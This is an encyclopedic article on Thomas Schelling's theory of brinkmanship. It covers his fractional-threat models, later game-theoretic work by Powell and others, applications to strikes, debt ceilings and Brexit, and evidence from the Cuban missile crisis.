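# Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance and the logic of brinkmanship

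## Schelling's answer to the problem of credible nuclear threats, 1956 to 1966

Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of a recognisable shared risk of disaster that one does not completely control. The American economist Thomas Schelling defined it this way in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how nuclear threats could work. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after any attack, an all-out war would ruin whichever of them began it. Schelling argued that a government therefore could not believably threaten to start such a war deliberately, but it could create a danger of one, and its opponent might give way to escape that danger. Economists and political scientists have since used the idea in game theory and in studying strikes and budget disputes, and more recently other writers have used it in arguments about artificial intelligence.

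The puzzle arose from actual policy. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, spoke of meeting Communist advances with "massive retaliatory power", a phrase that clearly implied possible nuclear war, according to This Day in Quotes' *Origins of the terms "massive retaliation" and "brinkmanship"*. Such a threat is easy to believe when a country is defending its own soil. Schelling remarked in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether those troops would defend France, or whether American missiles would be fired at Russia if France were attacked. The Frenchmen had reason to doubt this. If deterrence failed and Soviet forces moved, carrying out the threat would expose American cities to destruction for the sake of French ones, and a Soviet leader could work that out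 in advance.

A threat is credible if the other side believes the threatener would carry it out if defied. The usual way to make a doubtful threat credible is commitment, a step that prevents the threatener from backing down or penalises it for doing so. Schelling's standard case was the American garrison in Europe, a "trip wire" across the path of a Soviet advance. Because its soldiers would already be fighting, the United States could not stay out of the war even if it wanted to. The garrison served deterrence, the use of a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, the use of a threat to make an opponent do something or stop doing something, is harder than deterrence.

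Other strategists were working on the same problem. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, lectured on it in 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the published version of the lecture, Ellsberg argued that a threat is inherently implausible if carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can make it more credible by binding himself irrevocably or by putting up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or seem irrational, or actually be so. All these methods influence what the victim expects the threatener to choose. Schelling's contribution was to make the outcome depend partly on events that neither side controls.

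The word "brinkmanship" is older than Schelling's use of it, and it began as an insult. In *Life* magazine of 16 January 1956, Dulles told the journalist James Shepley that firm threats had kept the peace three times, in Korea, Indo-China and the Formosa (Taiwan) Strait, and added that "if you are scared to go to the brink, you are lost". Time's *Uproar Over a Brink* recorded the immediate outcry. The Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson accused Dulles of playing Russian roulette with the nation's life, and the *Daily Mirror* in London called him an "edgy gambler". Richard Rovere, in *Which Dulles?* (1956), thought the remark fairly harmless, a clumsy way of saying that diplomacy involves risks. On 25 February, in a speech at Hartford, Connecticut, Stevenson mocked Dulles for "boasting of his brinkmanship", on the pattern of "gamesmanship", then a fashionable word. Historians of the phrase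 generally credit Stevenson with coining it, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*, according to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Brinkmanship* (2025), also traces the word to a *New York Times* story of 1956. All three of Dulles's crises set the United States against China, as the arms control scholar Joshua Pollack pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), so Dulles had been threatening an opponent that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

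In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), the philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known comparison for brinkmanship, a word he credited to Dulles. He likened the policy to a sport of "youthful degenerates" in which two cars race towards each other along a white line and the first driver to swerve earns contempt. Game theorists took the sport's name, chicken, for a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does. A driver who could prove that he was unable to swerve would win, because the other would then have to swerve, but such proof is very hard to give with nuclear weapons.

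### The fractional threat

Schelling's first move was to make the threat smaller, because threats can fail. Unlike a promise, a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. If a man threatens to blow up himself and his victim when a threat of tear gas would have been enough, the excess does no harm as long as the victim complies. But the threatener may have misjudged what the other side wants, or the message may not have got through. The other side may have committed itself first, or may be unable to comply for reasons the threatener knows nothing about. Anyone who allows for these failures will want a less terrible punishment. If the only punishment available is a grenade, he can scale it down by threatening a chance that the grenade goes off.

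Chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict* turns this into a model with two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and either complies or defies. If Column complies, Row gains 1 and Column gets 0. If Column defies and Row lets it pass, Column gains 1 and Row gets 0. If Column defies and Row punishes, Row loses Y and Column loses X. Without a threat, Column will defy, because Row does better by doing nothing once defied. But Row can bind itself in advance to punish defiance with a set probability π, below one, and otherwise let it pass. Schelling called this a fractional threat.

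The lottery has to be frightening enough to work. Defiance brings Column 1 with probability 1 − π and a loss of X with probability π, so Column prefers to comply when

(1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π > 1/(1 + X).

It also has to be mild enough to be worth the risk of failure. Let P be the probability that Column defies anyway, for any of the reasons above. Row then gains 1 with probability 1 − P, and with probability P it faces its own lottery and an expected loss of πY. Making the threat beats staying silent when

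(1 − P) − PπY > 0, which means π < (1 − P)/(PY).

If X = 4, Y = 10 and P = 0.2 (illustrative numbers, not Schelling's), the chance of punishment must exceed 0.2 and stay below 0.4. Within that range Row wants the smallest chance that still works. A threat with a chance just above 0.2 is worth about 0.4 to Row (0.8 from the likely success, less 0.4 for the possible failure). A threat of certain punishment is worth −1.2, which is worse than making no threat, even though it would succeed four times in five. With the same X and Y, certain punishment is worth threatening only if the probability of failure is below one in eleven. Between one in eleven and one in three, only a fractional threat is worth making, and above one in three no threat is.

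Schelling described the assumption that P is fixed as special. It means that raising π deters no additional opponents. This would be true if there were two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and respond to the odds of prison, and those who steal for fun and do not. If burglars instead varied smoothly in the risk they would accept, each increase in π would deter a few more of them, and the smallest workable threat would no longer be the obvious choice. He also saw that chance matters rather little in this model, because the lottery is only a way to divide a punishment that comes in one size. If Row could inflict exactly a fifth of the punishment for certain, the algebra would be the same.

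### Why the threatener must lose control

The model also assumes that Row, once defied, will hold the lottery and abide by the result. But if the draw goes against both players, Row faces the same ruinous act as before, with the same reason to back out, and Column can foresee this. Replacing a certain threat with a lottery therefore lowers the expected harm without making the threat more credible.

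Chapter 8, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", addresses this gap. It begins with a rule that seems to exclude such threats: one should threaten that one *will* act, never that one *may*. A government that says it may retaliate has admitted that it is still free not to, and its opponent can easily guess which it would prefer when the time comes. Schelling's exception covers threats whose fulfilment depends partly on events the threatener does not control. These have the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty must come from something other than the threatener's will, such as an accident, a third party, or a government's own imperfect decision-making.

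The simplest case is two people in a rowing boat. If the man says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the woman will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, she has something to worry about, whether or not she thinks he is suicidal. But he has to actually put the boat in danger, since only saying that he might do so achieves nothing.

Schelling's ideal version was a black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would unquestionably provoke total war. Its owner tells the Soviet government the exact odds and demonstrates that the wheel will spin once a day until the Soviets meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. He never has to decide to go to war. A more automatic box may also be safer for the owner, because opponents who know he cannot switch it off have no reason to wait to see whether he loses his nerve.

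No government owned such a box, but Schelling thought a crisis did much the same job because it could lead to inadvertent war, which starts through accident, false alarm, misreading or loss of control, without anyone deciding to start it. When tension rises, both sides put their forces on alert, and each has more reason to act quickly for fear that the other will strike first, which makes a fatal mistake more likely. A Soviet leader who noticed this would see that the risk of war rose when he pressed and fell when he relaxed, even if he was sure that no American president would ever choose war over the issue. Such a threat can exist without anyone having intended it, and it can remain after one side has ignored it. Like a man who survives one round of Russian roulette, a Soviet government that pushed ahead without triggering a war would have learned little about the danger.

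Schelling argued that even a calm and orderly government is an imperfect decision system, so chance partly determines what it does in an emergency. Its decision can depend on who happens to be in the room, on whether a particular study has been finished, or on an officer with delegated authority who would decide differently from the president. Pollack notes that some later theorists rejected this part of the argument, insisting that people, not chance, start wars. The two positions are closer than they sound, because most of the accidents Schelling lists are human acts, such as panicking, misreading a signal or exceeding orders. His argument requires that the leaders making the threat cannot fully predict or prevent such acts.

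Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper towards the chasm, with footing so irregular that neither the person on it nor the onlookers can tell how much riskier the next step will be. Brinkmanship means going out onto that slope while roped to an adversary. Dulles's critics had imagined a cliff edge, where a statesman stands on firm ground and decides whether to jump. Such an edge would give nobody cause for fear, since nobody would jump. Schelling applied the same test to the popular maxim that one should "keep the enemy guessing". A country gives its enemy a real uncertainty to reckon with when its troops are so entangled in a disputed area that it does not itself know whether it could stay out of a fight. Leaving the enemy to guess about its motives looks like a bluff.

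### Limited war and the difficulty of compelling

Schelling's most consequential use of the idea concerned limited war, in which both sides hold back part of their force. He thought that any fighting between great powers raises the chance of a general war that neither wants, so a threat of limited war is also a threat of that added risk. A small force with no hope of winning could therefore still deter. Strategists usually asked whether Western troops in Europe could win a limited war, or at least resist until the Soviet Union had to choose between giving up and escalating, but Schelling thought this left out half of what the troops did. He replaced the single trip wire, which either works or does not, with a graduated series of them, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of detonation grows as the enemy moves from wire to wire.

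Threatening a risk of all-out war can be more prudent than threatening the war itself. A government that has threatened all-out war and finds its enemy unable to stop in time must either go through with it or lose its credibility. If it has threatened only a one-in-twenty risk, it can carry out the threat and still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding catastrophe. The side losing a limited war may therefore want to keep the risk of something worse "within moderate limits above zero" rather than make the war as safe as possible. It may even want to raise that risk by introducing new weapons, widening the area of conflict or taking on headstrong allies. It cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

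Schelling had little evidence beyond his own reading of recent events. In his opinion, the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded precisely because it was risky. He also suggested one could argue that fear of a similar risk had restrained China over the island of Quemoy. In 1960 nobody in the West could check either claim against Chinese or Soviet records.

Small risks are indispensable to compellence, which differs from deterrence in who has to move. To deter an advance, an army may only need to burn the bridges behind it and wait, since the enemy must then start the fight. To make an enemy retreat, Schelling wrote, one has to set fire to the grass with the wind blowing towards him. A deterrent threat can stand for years without being carried out, but a compellent one usually has to start hurting at once and continue until the other side complies, because often the only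 way to become committed to an action is to begin it. Nobody can begin a certain catastrophe as a means of persuasion, but a government might be willing to begin a 1% risk of catastrophe per week if the other side can comply quickly. The cumulative risk is about 10% after ten weeks and 23% after half a year.

A threat of this sort can end in disaster before the victim has time to obey. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. For the first few seconds, the driver bears the full danger of a crash, whatever the hitchhiker decides. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no threat to make.

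Chapter 7 gives the arithmetic for a similar case, in which the chance of accidental punishment is a fixed fraction a of the threatened chance, π. Row now gains 1 if no accident happens and loses Y if one does, so the threat is worth making only if π is below 1/[a(1 + Y)]. To have any effect, π must still exceed 1/(1 + X). With X = 4 and Y = 10, both conditions can hold only if a is less than 5/11. An oversized threat is merely superfluous in ordinary deterrence, but here it makes the risk of accident too high for the threat to be worth making.

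### A competition in risk-taking

An important difference between the roulette box and the examples of the boat and the car is that in the latter the threatener can stop. The man rocking the boat cannot control whether it tips while he rocks it, but since he can stop, his companion may sit still and hope he tires of it first. Schelling conceded in a footnote that a risk one can call off does not by itself win anything, and that one still has to win the war of nerves. But rocking the boat does gain the threatener something, because before he started, his companion won simply by doing nothing. Now both are in danger, and either can end it by giving way.

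That contest is the subject of "The Manipulation of Risk", the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Schelling returned there to the two climbers roped together near a cliff, and this time he spelled out when one can frighten the other. If the ground is firm, the edge clearly marked, the air still and both climbers steady, walking up to the edge frightens nobody, because neither climber can convincingly pretend that he is about to jump. With loose stones, gusts of wind and a tendency to dizziness, a climber can frighten the other by going closer, because he might fall by accident and pull the other down with him.

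Schelling made the same point with an altered game of chess. Besides a win, loss or draw, the game can end in disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. In the first version, disaster follows automatically if one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Careful players will never let this happen. Whoever crosses first deters the other from crossing, because the second crossing would mean deliberately choosing disaster, and nobody can credibly threaten to do that. In the second version, both pieces may be across the line, but after each turn that they remain there the referee rolls a die, and disaster follows if it comes up one.

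Now the second player can cross. The move carries a one-in-six chance of ruin, which a determined player might accept, and it puts pressure on the opponent to withdraw before the next roll. If neither withdraws, the accumulated risk is about 31% after two rolls and 42% after three. Stubborn players will often end in disaster even though neither chooses it. Skill at chess still matters, but so does how much risk each player will bear, which later theorists formalised as resolve.

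Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking and thought that much of international politics worked the same way. His main example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The side with the stronger army does not necessarily win such a competition. He also saw an advantage for the side that gives way, since it is easier to back away from a danger than to give in to an opponent's demands. A government that yields to an ultimatum shows everyone that its rival could intimidate it, but if it withdraws because the situation was slipping out of anyone's control, it can call the decision prudent. The rival was in the same danger, so it cannot easily object.

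## Mathematical models of brinkmanship and its use in strikes and budget disputes

In Schelling's altered game of chess, a player does not know how many rolls of the die his opponent will tolerate, and Schelling did not work out how many the player himself should tolerate. Game theorists, above all the American political scientist Robert Powell, took up that problem in the 1980s. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modelled a crisis as a series of moves in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve, the largest risk of disaster it would accept in order to prevail. The early models allowed only short crises. Powell acknowledged in *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, a chapter of his 1990 book, that in the longest crisis possible in the preceding chapter's model, each side took only two steps towards the brink before the defender submitted.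 Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, used a simpler model in which the risk rises continuously until one side quits or disaster occurs.

### Measuring resolve

Suppose that a side gains w if it prevails, loses s if it yields and loses d, a much larger amount, if events get out of control. Suppose also that it could be sure of prevailing by running a total risk r. Doing so would be worth w(1 − r) − dr on average, while yielding at once is worth −s. The risk is therefore acceptable as long as

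w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s, which means r ≤ (w + s)/(w + d).

A side's resolve, R, is the largest risk of disaster it will accept rather than give in. If a side gains w by winning, loses s by giving in and loses d in a disaster, then R = (w + s)/(w + d). With w = 1, s = 1 and d = 19, resolve is 2/20, or 10%. At that risk, the gamble is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, the same as giving in.

Under the formula, two governments that could destroy each other's countries can still differ in resolve, because resolve depends on what is at stake in the dispute as well as on how terrible the war would be. If one government's loss from yielding were 3 instead of 1, its resolve would double to 20%, even though neither side had gained any missiles.

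### Bidding in risk

In Powell's model, each side decides how high it will let the risk of disaster go before it quits. If one side will go to 6% and the other to 3%, the risk rises to 3%, the second side quits, and both sides have run a 3% risk. Powell compared this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid.

A losing bidder at an ordinary auction pays nothing, but in brinkmanship every bid exposes even the losing side to danger. A side that knows it will be outbid therefore does best to back down at the start. Powell concluded that no crisis occurs when both sides know which of them is more resolute, even if neither knows the other's exact limit. A crisis needs two governments that each think they have a fair chance of outlasting the other. Powell therefore expected the United States to leave the regimes of small nuclear states in place,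 since a regime fighting for survival will usually accept more risk than a distant power trying to remove it.

A side does not bid its full resolve either. Suppose it considers holding on for one more moment, during which the opponent will quit with probability q and disaster will strike with probability p. Compared with yielding now, it gains w + s in the first event and loses d − s in the second. Waiting pays only if

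q(w + s) > p(d − s).

With the numbers above, q must be more than nine times p. In Powell's example, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%. At first the weakest opponents drop out at little risk, but those who remain are tougher, and each further increase in risk adds less to the chance of victory. In Powell's equations, a side with 10% resolve quits once the accumulated risk reaches about 2.5%. Because its opponent quits first about half the time, the risk it actually runs averages about 1.5%. Powell chose the numbers for illustration, but with other numbers a government would still accept less risk for a chance of victory than for certain victory.

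Powell applied the model to missile defence. A defence that halves the expected harm from an attack cuts d from 19 to 9.5 and raises the defended country's resolve from 10% to 19%. That country can then press harder, and its opponent is more likely to back down. But if the opponent was clearly more resolute before, the defence makes the balance of resolve less clear, and crises occur that would otherwise never have begun. In Powell's calculations for a very resolute adversary, the defence must be nearly perfect to make a nuclear attack less likely than it would be with no defence.

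### Faster crises and stronger armies

According to Powell's summary, Nalebuff (1986) concluded in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* that if the danger in a crisis rises twice as fast, the sides quit sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. For example, a government prepared to run a 4% risk can stay for four days if the danger grows by one percentage point a day, but only two days if it grows by two points a day. The government is choosing how much risk to run, and time matters only as a measure of that risk.

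This neutrality result depends on both sides knowing how fast the danger is rising and being able to withdraw immediately. Neither assumption is safe when messages take hours to arrive or commanders conceal what their units are doing. Governments in Powell's model also cannot change how fast the danger rises and can only decide when to withdraw, whereas the man in Schelling's boat could choose how hard to rock it.

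Military strength does not matter in this version of the theory, which Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, found hard to reconcile with decisions in actual crises. A larger force is more likely to win the local fight, but using it may also make nuclear war more likely. In the revised model, the challenger first chooses how much force to bring, and the defender then chooses how much risk of escalation to attach to the fighting. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. If each increase in force raises the risk more sharply, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. Fear of a large war can therefore make small wars safer to start, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

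Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more risk. Accidents need time to happen, and an overwhelming force may end the fighting before one does. In Schram's model a war can end in a nuclear exchange, at a constant rate n, or in an ordinary victory, at a rate α/[p(1 − p)], where p is the defender's chance of winning. Lopsided wars end quickly. The chance that the war turns nuclear is

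n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)]).

One of his illustrations uses n = 0.04 and α = 0.1. With these values, an even fight has a 9% chance of causing nuclear war. The chance falls to 3.5% if one side is nine times as likely to win as the other.

Schram raises a second objection in the *Appendix For “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025). In Powell's model, the defender can set the nuclear risk publicly and believably, but a real defender would be tempted to claim a hair-trigger system it did not have. Troops are easier to see, but moving them changes the military balance as well as the risk, so the two are hard to adjust separately. Schram also finds that extra nuclear danger can weaken deterrence. When neither side values the territory very highly, the danger may make the defender unwilling to fight for it, and the defender then needs a stronger army to make resistance worthwhile. *Threading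 the Needle* (2025) concludes from the same trade-off that a state trying to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional force needs an option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

### Thirteen days as a game

These models show whether the risk rises or falls but seldom estimate its size in an actual crisis. The economists Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, tried to estimate it for the Cuban missile crisis, which they treated as a game of chicken repeated once a day from 16 to 28 October 1962. Each day both sides choose whether to concede. If only one side concedes, it loses L = 1 and the other gains W = 1. If both concede, each gets zero. If neither does, a disaster happens with a set probability, and otherwise the game continues the next day.

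Each side loses C in a disaster. Each knows its own C but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A side whose C is below 1 would rather have the disaster than concede, so one side in ten never gives in. Dixit and colleagues solved the game backwards from the last day, when disaster is certain if both hold out. Each day has a threshold, and a side concedes if its C is above it, so the sides with the most to lose concede first. On 26 October, for example, each side still in the game has about a 23% chance of conceding, so there is a 60% chance that neither does. If neither does, the assumed risk of disaster that day is 50%, so a crisis that reaches 26 October has a 30% chance of ending in disaster that day.

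| Day in October 1962 | Assumed risk if neither concedes | A side concedes if its C is above | Published cumulative risk | Cumulative risk counting earlier concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 19% | 13% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 30% | 15% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 46% | 16% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 53% | 16% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 58% | 16% |

The published result is a 58% cumulative chance of disaster. That figure depends on the assumed daily risks, which Dixit and colleagues call guesses. They fitted the risks for the middle days to estimates attributed to Kennedy, raised them sharply for the last two days because events seemed to be slipping out of control, and set the risk at 100% for 28 October because American invasion plans would then have gone ahead. Because the 58% results from these high assumed risks, it is not independent evidence of how near war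 was.

The running total also appears to contain an arithmetic error. The crisis reaches 28 October only if both sides have a C below about 1.4. The chance of that is only 2%, even before allowing for a disaster on an earlier day, yet the published total rises by five percentage points on the 28th. The calculation seems to treat crises that had already ended in a concession as still going on. Correcting for this lowers the total to about 16%, with one or both sides conceding in the remaining 84% of cases. In a revised version of the paper, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) still put the figure "near 60%".

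Nalebuff's result holds up well here, because the corrected total would stay close to 16% even if the danger had risen more slowly or more quickly. The total depends mainly on the values of winning, losing and disaster. The daily risks matter much more for estimating how lucky the world was, since the real crisis lasted until 28 October. On the assumed figures, two sides that both held out through the 27th would have had only a 4% chance of avoiding war that long, so either the world was extraordinarily lucky or the assumed risks are too high.

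### Strikes, debt ceilings and no-deal deadlines

Journalists call almost any hard bargaining before a deadline brinkmanship, but Powell sets two stricter conditions for applying the model. Both sides must consider some outcome worse than giving in, and they must be able to take steps that raise the risk of that outcome without choosing it outright. Dixit and colleagues add that the threatener must be able to remove the danger quickly once the other side complies, since otherwise the other side gains nothing by complying.

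A strike usually fails the second condition. The employer loses output and the workers lose wages every day it lasts, and both can see their losses growing. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which losses or risks mount until one side gives up, and much of the auction reasoning carries over. If both sides knew from the start which would give up first, they could settle without a stoppage. But in a strike the losses are certain. Powell's 2003 model has a separate term for the unavoidable losses from a conventional conflict, which he set at 1% of the loss from disaster for the United States and 10% for a small nuclear state. In most strikes, unavoidable losses make up nearly all of the total.

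A strike can destroy the firm. Bakers at Hostess Brands, the American maker of Twinkies, walked out in November 2012 while the company was already in bankruptcy, and a week later it moved to liquidate, eliminating about 18,000 jobs. Management had left little to chance. It gave the strikers a deadline for returning to work, announced that it would close the business if too few came back, and carried out this ordinary threat. A strike comes closer to Schelling's idea when nobody can tell how long lenders or customers will stay and the union deliberately uses that uncertainty.

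The US debt ceiling is a better fit. Congress sets a legal limit on federal borrowing. Once the debt reaches it, the Treasury can use special accounting measures to keep paying its bills for a while, but the money eventually runs out unless Congress acts. In 2011 the Republican majority in the House of Representatives refused to raise the limit unless President Obama accepted spending cuts. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner told Congress in April that the special measures would last until about 8 July. In May, after tax receipts came in higher than expected, he moved the date to 2 August. Obama signed a compromise on 2 August.

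Neither side knew exactly when the cash would run out or controlled how investors would behave as the date approached, and party leaders could not be certain of their own members' votes. The danger was shared, everyone could see it, and passing a bill would end it. Some of those involved also created it on purpose. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said afterwards that his party had learned that default was "a hostage that's worth ransoming". The standoff met Schelling's definition in its last weeks, but for most of the preceding months the chance of an accidental default was close to zero and the two sides were just waiting.

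Although no default took place, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2012 that the delay had raised the Treasury's borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion in the 2011 fiscal year. Some members of Congress disputed that the first condition held, arguing that the Treasury could pay bondholders first and put off other bills. Anyone who believed this had a low d in Powell's formula and so a high resolve, regardless of what a default would actually have done.

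The latest episode, in 2025, had an uncertain deadline but hardly any contest. The Treasury began its special measures in January, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in May that they might run out in August. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and could raise the debt limit without the Democrats, so the approaching deadline gave neither party much bargaining power. On 4 July President Trump signed a law that raised the limit by $5 trillion.

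The threat of a no-deal Brexit fits least well, because it was close to Schelling's clearly marked cliff edge, which frightens nobody. Under the European Union's treaty rules, Britain was due to leave on 29 March 2019 whether or not the two sides had agreed terms. Everyone knew the date, and Britain and the other 27 members could postpone it by agreement, as they did three times, to 12 April, 31 October and then 31 January 2020. Holding out for another week brought the deadline nearer but added little risk that Britain would leave by accident before it.

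Some chance remained, because a single member state could have vetoed a postponement and the British Parliament struggled to assemble a majority for anything. But the British government was mostly making a conventional threat to walk away, which had the usual problem of being hard to believe. Theresa May had tried to make it credible in 2017 by declaring that no deal was better than a bad deal, which amounts to denying that the first condition held. In September 2019 Parliament weakened the threat further with a law requiring her successor, Boris Johnson, to request a postponement if he had no agreement by 19 October.

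## The Cuban missile crisis and later nuclear crises as tests of the theory

Historians can often show that a crisis carried a danger of inadvertent war. To show that brinkmanship worked, they must also show that this danger changed an opponent's decision, which requires knowing what the opponent's leaders knew and when they knew it. The best-documented case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

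### What moved Khrushchev

On 16 October American officials showed President Kennedy photographs of missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. For the first few days his advisers seriously discussed only air strikes and invasion. Kennedy chose a milder option, a naval blockade, and announced it on television on 22 October. Dixit and colleagues regard the blockade as brinkmanship because Kennedy had started an operation he could not fully control and told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, how to end it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted the Navy to hold its line close to Cuba to give Soviet captains more time to reconsider, but the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures.

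The two governments had the least control over their forces on Saturday 27 October. A Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, the standard load during an alert. At sea, American forces dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member said 40 years later that two of the three officers whose consent was needed were ready to fire it, and that the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

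The submarine incident is the most famous of these episodes, but it is weak evidence for Schelling's theory. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the argument on board, so it cannot have made either of them give way. The same is true of an incident two days earlier, which Katzenstein (2025) retells in *The Missiles of 1962* from the political scientist Scott Sagan's archival research. A sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it, and at a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sent pilots running to their aircraft, believing that nuclear war had begun. Such incidents make the danger of inadvertent war very plausible, but they could not put pressure on leaders who did not know about them.

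Khrushchev knew about the two spy planes. According to his son Sergei's account in History News Network, he threatened to exile the officer responsible for the shootdown to Siberia because "Everything is hanging by a thread as it is." Kennedy decided not to retaliate against the missile site.

Soviet records suggest a limit to what these scares could have achieved. The Presidium, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, resolved on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it meant to look for a better bargain. Khrushchev made that offer privately on the 26th. The next day, in a public letter, he demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues suggest he grew bolder because the US Navy had been gentle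 with the ships it stopped and the American columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed the same exchange in print.

On the 28th Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He had apparently decided to do so before receiving Kennedy's latest offer, which the President's brother Robert had given to the Soviet ambassador the previous evening. The offer included a secret promise to take the missiles out of Turkey within a few months.

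The frightening events of the 27th therefore came too late to explain why the Soviet Union was willing to withdraw, but they may well explain why Khrushchev stopped holding out for more. He raised his demands when the danger seemed to be easing and dropped them when it became acute, as one would expect if he was responding to risk. But he had another reason to hurry. Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, partly credits Fidel Castro, who had frightened Khrushchev into believing that the United States was about to start a war. An American attack on Cuba would have been deliberate, so fear of one is different from fear of an accident, and Khrushchev had reason to fear both.

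Kennedy also made a concession, agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. They were obsolete and he had already wanted to replace them, but he hid the bargain, which would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it publicly. Because of that secrecy, Americans long remembered the crisis as a simple victory. The crisis is better evidence that a shared risk pushes both sides towards a settlement than that the side creating the risk gains the advantage.

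### The odds of war

Participants disagreed widely about how dangerous the crisis was. Ellsberg, who served on a government working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance of nuclear war at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kennedy thought it was 20% on the day the blockade took effect, and others later said he had put it at "between one out of three and even". At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that there had been about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, four times as many as he had believed, with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. He then put the chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99%.

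Ellsberg's estimate was low because he assumed that Khrushchev would choose rationally and would therefore have to back down in the face of overwhelming American nuclear superiority. He later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. Schelling had been just as relaxed. Katzenstein writes that Schelling was exuberant about Khrushchev's coming humiliation and could not understand the anxiety in the White House. This was odd, because Schelling himself had explained why such anxiety gives a threat its force.

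If Kennedy knowingly accepted a risk of nuclear war as high as one in three, and valued winning as much as he dreaded losing, then by Powell's formula for resolve he must have thought nuclear war at most five times as bad as giving in. It is easier to believe that he had not measured the risk, or that he settled on the figure afterwards. All the estimates of the risk are personal guesses, and the 13-round model of the crisis rests partly on them.

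### Reluctant risk-takers

*Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg (1985), provides the clearest evidence that American leaders used the risk of nuclear war deliberately. Trachtenberg found that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start it. He also found that they were willing to accept some of this risk and consciously manipulated it to affect Soviet options. These findings closely match Schelling's account, but they concern only the American side. Trachtenberg thought that little could be learned from the crisis about basic issues of nuclear policy.

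The political scientists Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, used interviews with Soviet officials and newly released documents to argue that manipulating the risk of war did more harm than good. American missiles in Turkey, a rapid American arms build-up and public claims of nuclear superiority had made Khrushchev feel weak, and he sent missiles to Cuba partly to protect himself. His own nuclear boasts had helped cause the build-up. Once the crisis began, both leaders feared war and looked for ways to reduce the danger. Lebow and Stein conclude that the two governments brought on the confrontation by trying to exploit the fear of nuclear war, which then restrained them.

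Powell answered part of this in a reply to Trachtenberg and Richard Betts, another scholar of nuclear crises. Both took the theory to mean that leaders should be keen to run risks. In Powell's version, leaders do not want to raise the risk and do so only because backing down looks even worse, so Kennedy's caution is compatible with brinkmanship. But Powell did not address how the crisis started. In his model, a government that is clearly the more resolute faces no challenge, whereas Lebow and Stein describe displays of resolve that provoked one.

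Lebow and Stein's second case is the Middle East war of October 1973. Israeli forces kept fighting the Egyptians after a ceasefire that Moscow and Washington had arranged, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops on his own. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide. No Soviet troops went to Egypt, but according to Lebow and Stein, Brezhnev had never intended to send any, because he and his colleagues already feared being drawn into a war that could escalate. The alert angered and humiliated them without changing their plans.

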